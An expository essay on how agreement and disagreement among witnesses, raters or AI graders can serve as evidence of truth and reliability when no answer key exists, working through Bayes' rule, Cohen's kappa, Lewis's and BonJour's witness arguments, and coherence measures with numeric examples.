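# Agreement and disagreement as evidence of reliability when there is no answer key

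## Judging sources without an answer key

People often have to rely on answers that nobody can check. For example, a court may hear witnesses to an event that nobody recorded, or a company may have several AI models grade work that nobody has marked. They can still compare the answers to see who agrees with whom, how often, and about what. Philosophers and statisticians have studied for decades what one can infer from these patterns about the truth and about the people, instruments or programs that gave the answers.

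In a small medical dataset from 1979, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded the patient's fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others once, which makes 315 grades. No list of true grades existed, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each anaesthetist erred. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, later fitted a modern version of the model to the same data. Their estimated grades were near-certain for 40 patients and less certain for the other five, one of whom had a 60% probability of belonging in grade 2 and a 40% probability of belonging in grade 1. These estimates rest on the anaesthetists' grades and on assumptions about how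 graders make mistakes, so even the near-certain ones deserve little confidence if the assumptions fail.

### What agreement might support

Suppose that all five anaesthetists put a patient in grade 2. An onlooker may conclude that the patient belongs in grade 2, or that these are good anaesthetists. A sixth colleague, who chose grade 3, may conclude that it is time to reconsider. One of these conclusions can be right when another is wrong, although it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

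Even good graders can all be wrong about a particular patient if the form left out a heart condition, because skill in reading forms can't reveal what was omitted. Poor graders can also agree and be right. Where most patients belong in grade 2, an anaesthetist who writes 2 on every form will usually be correct, and two who do this will never disagree. Whether the sixth colleague should give way to the other five depends on what that colleague knows. Someone who has examined the patient in person has evidence that the other five lack, so five readings of one form may be a weaker reason to yield than they seem. Someone who skimmed the same form at the end of a shift has much less evidence to set against theirs.

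### The basic terms

An *agent* is anyone or anything that gives an answer or a score, such as a witness, an expert, a bathroom scale or an AI model. An *answer key* is a list of known correct answers against which one could score the agents. Batchelder and Romney (1988) wrote *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* with anthropologists in mind. A researcher can write sensible yes-or-no questions for members of an unfamiliar culture without knowing which answers the culture counts as correct. The truth here is itself something like a consensus, whereas in a criminal trial the defendant was either at the scene or elsewhere, whatever the witnesses agree on. The anaesthetists' case falls somewhere in between, and Pullin and colleagues caution that a "true" category must be meaningful and well defined before anyone can estimate it.

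*Reliability* is how often an agent's answers are true. A witness who gets 80 facts out of 100 right has a reliability of 80%. For graded scores, reliability is how closely the scores follow the facts. A single figure doesn't distinguish a wrong yes from a wrong no, so Batchelder and Romney describe each informant by two rates. The *hit rate* is how often the informant says yes when the true answer is yes, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often the informant says yes when the true answer is no. Pullin and colleagues also analysed five dentists' readings of X-rays, which show why both rates are needed. According to the fitted model, four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at recognising decay than health.

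*Partial evidence is* the relevant information that one agent has, and *pooled evidence* is everything that all the agents know together. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack. Ann sees only that it is red, and Bob sees only that it is a jack, queen or king. For Ann, the chance that it is the king of hearts is 1 in 26, and for Bob it is 1 in 12. Together they know that it is one of six cards, so the chance is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Averaging their two answers gives only 6%. Agents who share their conclusions but not their reasons can therefore remain far from the answer that the pooled evidence supports, even if they are all honest and competent.

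The *agreement rate* is the share of questions on which two agents give the same answer. If they match on 90 of 100 questions, the rate is 90%. The measure is appealing largely because anyone can compute it without an answer key.

*Conditional independence* takes a little more care. It means that, given the truth, one agent's answer tells nothing about another's. Two thermometers in a garden rise and fall together because both follow the weather, so their readings are not independent in the everyday sense. But for someone who already knows the actual temperature, a high reading on one thermometer may be no reason to expect a high reading on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* has the formal version for two witnesses. Let A be a claim, let E₁ and E₂ be the first and second witness's reports that A is true, and read P(X | Y)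 as "the probability of X given Y". Then conditional independence requires both of the following:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

The condition has to hold both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two witnesses who have read the same mistaken newspaper story violate it when the claim is false, because if one makes the error, the other is more likely to make it too.

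### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much a report should change someone's mind depends partly on how plausible its content was beforehand. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before the new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that in medical diagnosis it makes sense to start with the base rate, or how common a disorder is among people like the patient. The *likelihood ratio*, or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

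The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If there is one sick person for every four healthy ones, the odds of sickness are 1:4, which is a probability of 1/5, or 20%. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a patient whose prior odds of being sick are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, so a positive result is three times as probable if the patient is sick, a likelihood ratio of 3:1. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives odds of 3:4 after a positive test. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts these odds to a probability of 3/7, or about 43%, that the patient is sick.

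Counting people gives the same result. Among 100 such people, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. Of these, 18 of the sick and 24 of the healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42 people with a positive result are sick. Despite the 90% hit rate, a person who tests positive is more likely to be healthy than sick.

The likelihood ratio matters more than the hit rate. A test that comes back positive for everybody has a perfect hit rate, but its likelihood ratio is 1:1, so a positive result leaves the odds unchanged. When pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. A second positive result from an independent test of the same quality would take the odds from 3:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. Running the same contaminated blood sample through the same machine again would also produce a second positive result, but that result should barely change the odds.

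### Consistency and correctness

A scale that always reads two kilograms too high is consistent but wrong. Repeating the measurement will not reveal the error, and neither will using a second scale from the same badly adjusted batch.

Statistical vocabulary makes it easy to mistake agreement for accuracy. *Inter-rater reliability*, a standard statistic in psychology and medicine, measures how consistently different raters label the same items, not how often they are right. Walter and Irwig, writing about classifications for which error-free measures are hard to obtain, use "reliability" to mean reproducibility or repeatability. They also warn against assuming that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always accurate and scoring everyone else against it. That biases the other observers' estimated error rates, because whenever the senior clinician is wrong, a junior who got the diagnosis right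 appears to have made a mistake.

Consistency is still worth having. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on AI programs that write software, treats it as a precondition for using experts' labels as a standard. If experts cannot apply the same written criteria consistently, a model that reproduces one expert's decisions may only be learning that expert's habits. But Jarmak distinguishes agreeing with another grader from tracking a verifiable outcome, and a grader may do the first without the second.

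The raw agreement rate can be misleadingly high, even as a measure of consistency. If two raters each pass 90% of items at random, without looking at them, both will pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both will fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They will agree on 82% of items by chance alone.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that raters achieve with the agreement to expect if each had handed out the same proportions of labels independently:

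kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In Jarmak's example, two raters grade 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, so their observed agreement is 90%. Each passes 90 items in total, so the expected agreement is the 82% just calculated, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If both raters pass everything, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This is reasonable, since we can't tell from labels that never vary whether a rater can distinguish good from bad.

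Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records, with 20 observations per item. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.027. Nearly all the answers were the same, so almost any set of raters would have matched. The low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless, because the records may have contained too few cases on which care would have made a difference.

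Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time on both good and bad items, with conditionally independent errors, agree on 82% of items whatever the mix. If half of the items are good, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 90% are good, expected agreement rises to about 70% and kappa drops to 0.39, although the raters are just as accurate. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from batches with different mixes or to set a fixed threshold for a "good" kappa.

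A more serious limit is that agreement beyond chance need not come from knowledge. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, which deals with criticism of Cohen's formula and a newer rival, divides agreements into those that arise by chance and those that are "due to knowledge". But a rater who copies a neighbour also agrees far more often than chance would predict, and so do two raters who learned the same mistake from the same textbook. The table below compares five imaginary pairs who grade a batch in which half of the items are good.

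| How the pair grades | Agreement rate | Kappa | How often each is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 90% of items at random | 82% | 0 | 50% |
| Each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 82% | 0.64 | 90% |
| Each is wrong 90% of the time, with independent errors | 82% | 0.64 | 10% |
| One tosses a coin and the other copies the result | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Both pass everything | 100% | undefined | 50% |

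Unlike the agreement rate alone, kappa distinguishes the random raters from the skilled ones. But it does not distinguish the skilled pair from the pair that is nearly always wrong, and it is highest for the pair in which one rater flips a coin and the other copies the answers. Batchelder and Romney had the same problem with their general model. If every answer in the key is reversed and each informant's hit rate and false-alarm rate are swapped, the model fits the responses equally well. They suggest choosing between the two keys by assuming that most informants say yes more often when the correct answer is yes than when it is no. This assumption is usually sensible, but it has to come from outside the agreement data.

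### Agreement for the wrong reasons

When several agents hold different partial evidence and nobody has an answer key, their agreement or lasting disagreement may help show which claims to believe and which agents to trust. The philosopher C. I. Lewis made a serious case for optimism in 1946. He argued that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the most likely explanation is that the story is true, because a false witness could have told many different stories.

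The strength of agreement as evidence depends largely on whether the agents reached their answers independently. The likelihood ratio for agreement on a claim compares the probability that the agents would agree on it if it were true with the probability that they would agree on it if it were false. The second probability is tiny for Lewis's witnesses, but it is often large when witnesses talk to one another before the trial, experts learn from the same teachers, or AI models share training data and instructions. Jarmak describes how five AI models could all repeat a software option that does not exist, and how four votes would defeat a correct but less familiar answer. If a group would agree on a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so unanimity raises even odds only to 3:2, a probability of 60%.

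Philosophers call a broader form of this worry the isolation objection to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, and it is hard to see how that could be a guide to the world outside. Rival sets of beliefs can each be perfectly coherent and still contradict one another, so at most one of them can be wholly true. Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Similarly, at least some of the answers from a panel of agents must depend on the facts.

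Disagreement is less open to this worry. Two agents may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, but if they give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, whatever the cause.

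## Agreement as support for what the witnesses say

C. I. Lewis used the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story to help explain why people may trust their memories, even though any single memory could be mistaken. In the passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lewis allows that each report may do little to confirm the story, and that the story may have been improbable at the start. But Lewis argues that false witnesses would be very unlikely to match by chance, comparing it to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

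The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the witnesses must be independent. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) quotes Lewis's remark that, without this requirement, unreliable reporters could serve the truth by getting together and making their stories match. Second, each report needs at least a little credibility of its own. Lewis insisted that if remembering something gave no reason at all to believe it, no amount of agreement among memories would help. Third, there must be many ways to be wrong, and false witnesses must not favour one of them.

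### A model with ten suspects

An example in Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* starts with a crime that has ten suspects, exactly one of whom did it, and no evidence yet favouring one over another. One suspect, Smith, therefore has a 10% probability of being guilty, or odds of 1:9. Now suppose that witnesses come forward. Each has a 20% chance of being reliable, independently of who did it and of whether the other witnesses are reliable. A reliable witness always names the culprit, while an unreliable one picks one of the ten suspects at random and so is right one time in ten.

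If Smith is guilty, a witness can name Smith by being reliable, or by being unreliable and lucky:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

If Smith is innocent, only an unreliable witness can name Smith:

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

The likelihood ratio of one report is 0.28/0.08, or 3.5. The reports are conditionally independent, so each of them multiplies the odds by 3.5:

After one report: 3.5:9, a probability of 0.28

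After two reports: 12.25:9, a probability of 0.58

After three reports: 42.9:9, a probability of 0.83

Counting cases confirms the middle figure. In 10,000 such crimes, Smith is guilty of 1,000, and two witnesses both name Smith in about 78 of those. They also both name Smith in about 58 of the 9,000 crimes that Smith did not commit. Smith is therefore guilty in about 78 of the 136 cases where both witnesses name Smith, or about 58%. Each witness names the wrong person 72% of the time, but when three of them agree, there is an 83% chance that they are right.

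The result depends on how the witnesses are related. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) uses a version from Olsson in which two witnesses are either both reliable or both unreliable, perhaps because they stood together near the crime or far from it. With the same 20% chance of reliability, two matching reports raise the probability of guilt to 0.74 instead of 0.58, because there is a 20% chance that both witnesses know the answer, compared with 4% when their reliability is independent.

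Other connections between witnesses make their agreement worthless. Suppose a guilty Smith has a 30% chance of being named by each witness but a 5% chance of being named by both, since they were watching different exits. An innocent Smith has a 10% chance of being named by each and a 5% chance of being named by both, because the witnesses sometimes plot together against him. One accusation triples the odds of guilt, but a second returns them to their original value, because both witnesses name Smith 5% of the time whether or not he is guilty. *The corroboration paradox* (2013) discusses such failures, including John Pollock's view that they are rare enough to ignore unless there is some reason to suspect one. In *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) show that conditional independence rules them out when each report supports guilt by itself, although weaker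 conditions also work.

### The number of ways to be wrong

The table keeps the 20% chance of reliability and changes only the number of suspects.

| Suspects | Before any report | One report | Two reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 58% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 87% | 99% |

Smith is much less likely to be guilty at first when there are a hundred suspects than when there are two, and he is still less likely to be guilty after one witness names him. After a second witness names him, he is more likely to be guilty with a hundred suspects, because two witnesses who were guessing would both name him only once in 10,000 times, compared with once in four times with two suspects.

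Agreement on a specific detail therefore raises the odds more than agreement on something vague. Suppose that five of the ten suspects are men, including Smith, and that the witnesses say only whether the culprit was a man or a woman. A guesser is right half the time, so a report of "a man" has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Two such reports multiply the odds by 2.25, compared with 12.25 when both witnesses name Smith, and they leave Smith's probability of guilt at 14%. The probability that the culprit was a man rises to 69%, which is higher than the 58% for Smith after two accusations, but it was already 50% before anyone spoke. Olsson similarly contrasts two witnesses who both say that Steve did it with two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. The first pair's agreement is more striking, although what they agree on was less probable beforehand.

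A low starting probability helps only when it comes from the number of alternatives. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, separates claims that are improbable because they are specific, such as the number of the winning ticket in a fair lottery, from claims that are improbable by type, such as having met a neighbour walking an elephant. A good alibi makes Smith's guilt improbable by type. Suppose the alibi lowers the starting probability to 1% but guessers still choose among ten suspects. Two accusations then raise the probability to only 11%, compared with the 87% in the bottom row of the table.

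Lewis's argument also depends on false witnesses not favouring any particular story. In one of McGrew's examples, a witness who is right 75% of the time announces the winner of a lottery with 100 tickets. If the witness has no reason to prefer any number, the announcement that ticket 1 won raises the probability that it did from 1% to 75%. In another version, the witness's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her. If ticket 1 won, she is right 85% of the time. If another ticket won, she is right 75% of the time, and 40% of her false reports name ticket 1. When she announces ticket 1, the probability that it won rises to only 8%. If she announces ticket 2 instead, against her own interest, the probability that ticket 2 won is 83%.

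The difference is clearer with a second witness of the same kind in each story. If two neutral witnesses independently announce ticket 1, it is 99.9% probable, but if both witnesses are under the same threat, it is 42% probable, even if they have never met.

Honest eyewitnesses can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance when an innocent person looks like the culprit. In-Mind's *Seeing and Believing* describes how Kirk Bloodsworth was sentenced to death in the United States for the 1984 rape and murder of a child. Five eyewitnesses testified against him, but he was later exonerated. Five matching reports would have made guilt 98% probable in the ten-suspect model, but random guessing does not explain why all five witnesses identified the same wrong man.

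### Witnesses with no credibility

In 1985, the philosopher Laurence BonJour accepted most of Lewis's argument but thought that the witnesses needed no initial credibility. He argued that if they were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if they were all known to be habitual liars. This mattered to him because it seemed to show how beliefs could justify one another without any of them having initial credibility.

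In the usual probabilistic sense, a witness has no credibility on a claim if the witness's report leaves the claim's probability unchanged. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1. Two conditionally independent reports have a combined ratio of 1 × 1 = 1, so their agreement also leaves the probability unchanged. Michael Huemer published a proof of this for two witnesses in 1997. Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different facts that fit together, such as one who says that Robert has a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal.

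Witnesses who are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers can still have plenty of individual credibility. Suppose that twenty such witnesses independently name Smith from ten equally likely suspects. A truth-teller always names the culprit, and a liar names one of the nine innocent suspects at random, so twenty liars would almost certainly not all name the same person. The probability that a witness names Smith is 0.5 if Smith is guilty and 0.5 × 1/9, or about 0.056, if Smith is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 9, so one report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%.

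The likelihood ratio is 1 only if a witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Roche reports how Tomoji Shogenji uses this case to answer the argument from surprise. With three such witnesses, the chance that all are truthful is 1/729 of the chance that all are lying. The chance that three liars would all pick a particular innocent suspect is also 1/729. It would therefore be very surprising for all three to name Smith, but equally surprising whether or not he did it.

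BonJour was partly right about habitual liars. A witness who lies 80% of the time still names the culprit twice as often as chance would, and if three such witnesses independently name Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises to 56%. Witnesses who lie 95% of the time do worse than chance, and if two of them name Smith, the probability falls to about 2%. For their agreement to support what they say, witnesses must be right more often than they would be by guessing. When there are many possible answers, they can meet that standard and still be wrong most of the time.

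Knowing nothing about a witness is also different from knowing that the witness is useless. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche argues that a fair test of coherentism should assume ignorance about whether a person's ways of forming beliefs are reliable, not that the beliefs have no credibility. This seems the right reply to the claim that the theorem alone refutes coherentism. But it gives up BonJour's stronger claim, since most ways of spelling out ignorance leave some chance that the source is reliable.

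If enough witnesses agree, their reports can make guilt probable even when each witness has only a small chance of being reliable. If that chance is 1% in the ten-suspect model, twenty matching reports raise the probability of guilt to 43%, and fifty raise it to 93%. Three raise it to only 13%, compared with 83% when the chance of reliability is 20%. Lewis held that nobody needs to specify the initial credibility of memories as long as it is above zero. Olsson objects that without a figure one cannot tell whether the agreement is strong enough to rely on. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) concludes that the strong link Lewis wanted between agreement and probability depends on the Principle of Indifference, the controversial rule of giving possibilities equal probabilities when one has no reason to prefer any of them.

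### Attempts to get support from nothing

The theorem assumes that the witnesses are conditionally independent and that they have no credibility, and a coherentist can reject either assumption. Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, came to think that the earlier proof required too much independence. The independence condition was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other. Huemer argues that it is enough to require that the second witness be more likely to agree with the first witness's claim if it is true than if it is false. The table gives an example that meets this weaker condition.

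| Who names Smith | Chance if Smith is guilty | Chance if Smith is innocent | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| Only the first | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Only the second | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Neither | 85% | 81% | 10.4% |

Each witness names Smith 10% of the time whether Smith is guilty or innocent, so neither has any credibility alone. Yet when both name Smith, the probability of guilt rises from 10% to 36%. The example satisfies Lewis's definition of independence, which covered only the case in which the claim is false. BonJour's idea is therefore consistent with probability theory, but it has two odd consequences. If only one witness names Smith, that has to count in Smith's favour, and if neither does, that has to count slightly against Smith. Huemer proved that the second consequence is unavoidable on these assumptions.

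To avoid it, Huemer proposes a different definition of no credibility: a report should leave the probability unchanged when the other witness does not make the same report. In the table, this raises the two 5% entries for lone accusations of a guilty Smith to 9% and lowers the 85% to 77%. A lone accusation then leaves the probability of guilt at 10%, and silence no longer raises it. But the first witness now names Smith 14% of the time if he is guilty and 10% of the time if he is innocent, so the first report raises the probability of guilt to 13% before anyone hears from the second witness. The definition always has this result. If the second witness's agreement would raise the probability and the lack of it would leave the probability unchanged, the first report alone must raise it, because its effect is an average of those two cases. The reply lets the theory keep the name "coherentism",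 but only by allowing the sort of credibility that Lewis required. Huemer still considers the theory implausible for other reasons.

Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the impossibility results do not apply to agreement on incidental details. Suppose that each witness has a 10% chance of accusing Smith, whether or not he is guilty, and that every accuser also mentions the colour of the culprit's hat. If Smith is guilty, the accusers saw the crime and remember the hat. If he is innocent, they each invent one of ten equally likely colours. One accusation that mentions a green hat leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at its initial 10%, and so do two accusations if we ignore the hat colours. But two accusers are ten times as likely to both mention a green hat if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent, so their agreement raises the probability of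 his guilt to 53%.

Here agreement supports a claim that neither report supported alone, because real witnesses share a source of information, the hat, which people who invent their reports lack. The reports are independent given both Smith's guilt and the colour of the hat, but not given Smith's guilt alone. This limits the theorem, and it fits the way detectives compare statements. The support still comes from observation, because if Smith is guilty, his accusers are reporting something they saw.

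Poston accepts the theorem but disputes the lesson drawn from it. Poston once noticed an odd shadow in a toddler's bedroom at night. A day later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that a six-year-old said "Oh, it's a snake" while playing. By Poston's account, none of these events alone made a snake in the house more probable, since small children often talk about imaginary animals. Together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. Poston argues that the agreement changed how strongly each report counted as evidence. Similarly, a sensible person who was certain a coin was fair would stop being certain after seeing 723 heads in 1,000 tosses, even though Bayes' rule can never reduce a probability of 1.

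This reply changes how people revise their probabilities and keeps the arithmetic of the model. It plausibly describes how someone comes to take a source seriously, but the agreement does not determine how seriously. Someone who was certain that three witnesses were guessing, and now gives each a 1% chance of being reliable, should think Smith 13% likely to be guilty. If they instead give each witness a 20% chance, the figure should be 83%. Poston also offers a model that treats "the evidence is coherent" as a separate piece of evidence. Under the model's conditions for independence and lack of individual credibility, that evidence can raise the probability of a claim, but it can also lower it.

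A more radical option is to stop using probabilities. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses the philosopher Paul Thagard's ECHO model, which scores a set of accepted and rejected claims by counting the explanatory links and conflicts it is consistent with. With one report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" tie at 2 points. With two matching reports from witnesses who had no observed contact, the view that both are truthful and independent scores highest, with 12 points. The view that both are misleading and colluded gets 11, because it doesn't explain why nobody saw them in contact.

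That margin is small, and the count is the same for two suspects as for a hundred. Poston's set-up also assumes that misleading witnesses can agree only by colluding. This is reasonable when there are many possible false stories, but two independent liars answering the same yes-or-no question will always agree.

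## Agreement as support for the witnesses' reliability

When two witnesses both name Smith, Smith looks more likely to be guilty and the witnesses look more trustworthy. We can also calculate the second effect in the ten-suspect model, where each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable. In this section, *trust* in a witness means the probability that the witness is reliable. It can rise or fall even if nobody ever learns who committed the crime.

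### How agreement and conflict change trust

Trust in the witness stays at 20% after a single accusation, because reliable and unreliable witnesses are equally likely to make it. A reliable witness names Smith only if Smith is guilty, which has a 10% probability, and an unreliable witness also names Smith 10% of the time.

A second witness makes a difference. The table follows 10,000 crimes with two witnesses each.

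| Who is reliable | Crimes | Witnesses agree | Witnesses conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1,600 | 160 | 1,440 |
| Only the second | 1,600 | 160 | 1,440 |
| Neither | 6,400 | 640 | 5,760 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,360 | 8,640 |

The first witness is reliable in 560 of the 1,360 crimes where the two agree, so agreement raises the probability that this witness is reliable from 20% to 41%. When they disagree, the first witness is reliable in 1,440 of 8,640 crimes, and the probability falls to 17%. The figures for the second witness are the same.

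Agreement doubles trust here, from 20% to 40%, while conflict lowers it by only about three percentage points. Anyone who thought both witnesses were probably guessing should have expected a conflict, which occurs in 86% of the crimes, and so learns little from one. Agreement is rarer, so it has to change trust more, because the two new figures, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the original 20%.

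With an initial trust of 90%, the pattern reverses. Both witnesses are reliable in 8,100 of the 10,000 crimes, exactly one is in 1,800, and neither is in 100. They conflict in 1,620 crimes with one reliable witness and 90 with none. The first witness is reliable in 810 of these 1,710 crimes, so conflict cuts trust from 90% to 47%, whereas agreement raises it only to 99%. Conflict lowers trust so much because two reliable witnesses can't name different culprits, which rules out by far the most likely case, that both are reliable. Since at most one of them can be reliable after a conflict, two witnesses who started out equally trusted can't end up above 50%.

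When two witnesses conflict, the less trusted one loses more trust. For example, if trust is 90% in the first witness and 20% in the second, a conflict lowers these figures to 88% and 2%. This is sensible if the initial figures were right, but if the second witness is in fact the more reliable one, that witness wrongly loses almost all trust.

A majority can also raise trust in its members. If trust in each of three witnesses starts at 20%, and two name Smith while the third names Jones, trust rises to 37% in each of the first two and falls to 11% in the third. One question is therefore enough to rank witnesses roughly without an answer key, though methods that use many questions can do better. The ranking assumes that the two who agreed did not make the same mistake for the same reason.

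The plausibility of the accusation also matters, because witnesses who agree on something far-fetched can end up less trusted than before they spoke. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, assume that an unreliable witness makes a claim exactly as often as the claim is true. They call this a useful idealisation, and it suits a line-up of equally likely suspects. It does not suit a case where Smith has a good alibi, so that his probability of guilt is only 1%, but guessers still name him 10% of the time. One accusation then lowers the probability that the accuser is reliable from 20% to 2%, and a matching accusation from a second witness raises it only to 8%.

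### Measuring how well claims fit together

Witnesses often report different facts that fit together, such as that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the right type of gun and that he deposited a large sum the next day. To compare such cases, philosophers use a *coherence measure*, a number for how well a set of claims fits together, computed only from the claims' probabilities. Tomoji Shogenji proposed one in 1999:

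Shogenji measure = P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ))

It shows how many times more probable it is that all the claims are true than it would be if they were unrelated. Unrelated claims score 1, and claims that cannot all be true score 0. Olsson and David Glass independently proposed a different measure in 2002:

Olsson-Glass measure = P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) / P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ)

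This is the share of cases in which all the claims are true, out of those in which at least one is true, so it runs from 0 to 1. The table applies both measures to pairs of reports about the ten suspects.

| First witness | Second witness | Shogenji | Olsson-Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Smith | 10 | 1 |
| Smith, Jones or Brown | Smith, Jones or Brown | 3.3 | 1 |
| Smith or Jones | Smith or Brown | 2.5 | 0.33 |
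| Smith | Jones | 0 | 0 |

The Olsson-Glass measure equals 1 whenever witnesses fully agree, however vague their claim and however many of them make it. The Shogenji measure is higher when the claim is more specific or more witnesses agree. Olsson suggested that the Olsson-Glass measure captures how much the reports agree, and the Shogenji measure how striking their agreement is.

The two measures can rank cases in opposite orders. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, imagine two witnesses, one who reports that Mr A attended a party and one who reports that Ms B did. In one version, Mr A has a 90% chance of going, and Ms B, who avoids him, has a 60% chance if he goes and a 90% chance if he doesn't. In the other, Mr A has only a 10% chance of going, and Ms B, who likes his company, has a 50% chance if he goes and a 10% chance if he doesn't. The Olsson-Glass measure is higher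 for the first version, at 0.55 against 0.26, because both people will probably be there. The Shogenji measure is higher for the second, at 3.6 against 0.95. Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit together better in the second version, since in the first each person's presence makes the other's less likely.

They also object that adding a claim can never raise the Olsson-Glass measure, even when the addition makes the claims fit together better. For example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin.

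### Why no measure always tracks truth

A coherence measure is *truth-conducive* if, other things being equal, a higher score always means that the reported claims are more likely to be true, and *reliability-conducive* if it always means that the witnesses are more likely to be reliable. Both definitions require other things to be equal because reliable witnesses may tell a less coherent story than unreliable ones and still deserve more belief.

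Two proofs show that no useful measure is truth-conducive, even for independent witnesses who each have some credibility. Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. The next table shows what happens when both name Smith, with an initial trust of 20% and different numbers of suspects.

| Suspects | Probability of guilt at first | Shogenji measure | Probability of guilt after both reports | Trust in each witness after both reports |
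|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

As the number of suspects in the table increases, trust rises steadily, but the probability of guilt falls and then rises. Adding suspects lowers the starting probability of guilt, but it also makes guessers less likely to agree by chance. The first effect outweighs the second only when there are few suspects. With an initial trust of 20%, the probability of guilt is lowest with six suspects.

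The turning point depends on the initial trust, so no coherence measure can rank these cases correctly at every level of trust. When both witnesses make the same claim, a coherence measure can depend only on that claim's initial probability. A measure that scores the case with 100 suspects above the case with two matches the table, where the probability of guilt ends up at 87% and 69%. But if trust starts at 1% instead of 20%, the probability of guilt ends up at 4% with 100 suspects and 51% with two, so the same ranking is wrong. The opposite ranking is right at 1% but wrong at 20%. Olsson proved that some level of trust produces a counterexample to any measure that does not give all such cases the same score. The Olsson-Glass measure avoids the counterexample only because it gives them all the same score, and so it can't distinguish between them.

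One might complain that this comparison is unfair, because a claim with an initial probability of 1% starts far behind a claim with 50%. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, meet this complaint with sets of three claims that have the same initial probability of being jointly true. They define reliability differently, by how much less often a witness reports a false claim than a true one. If a witness reports false claims a tenth as often as true ones, the ratio *x* is 0.1 and the reliability is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Let a₀ be the initial probability that none of the three claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. After three independent reports,

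P(all three true) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Each false claim requires one more mistaken witness, so it brings in another factor of x.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false at first | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true after reports, reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true after reports, reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

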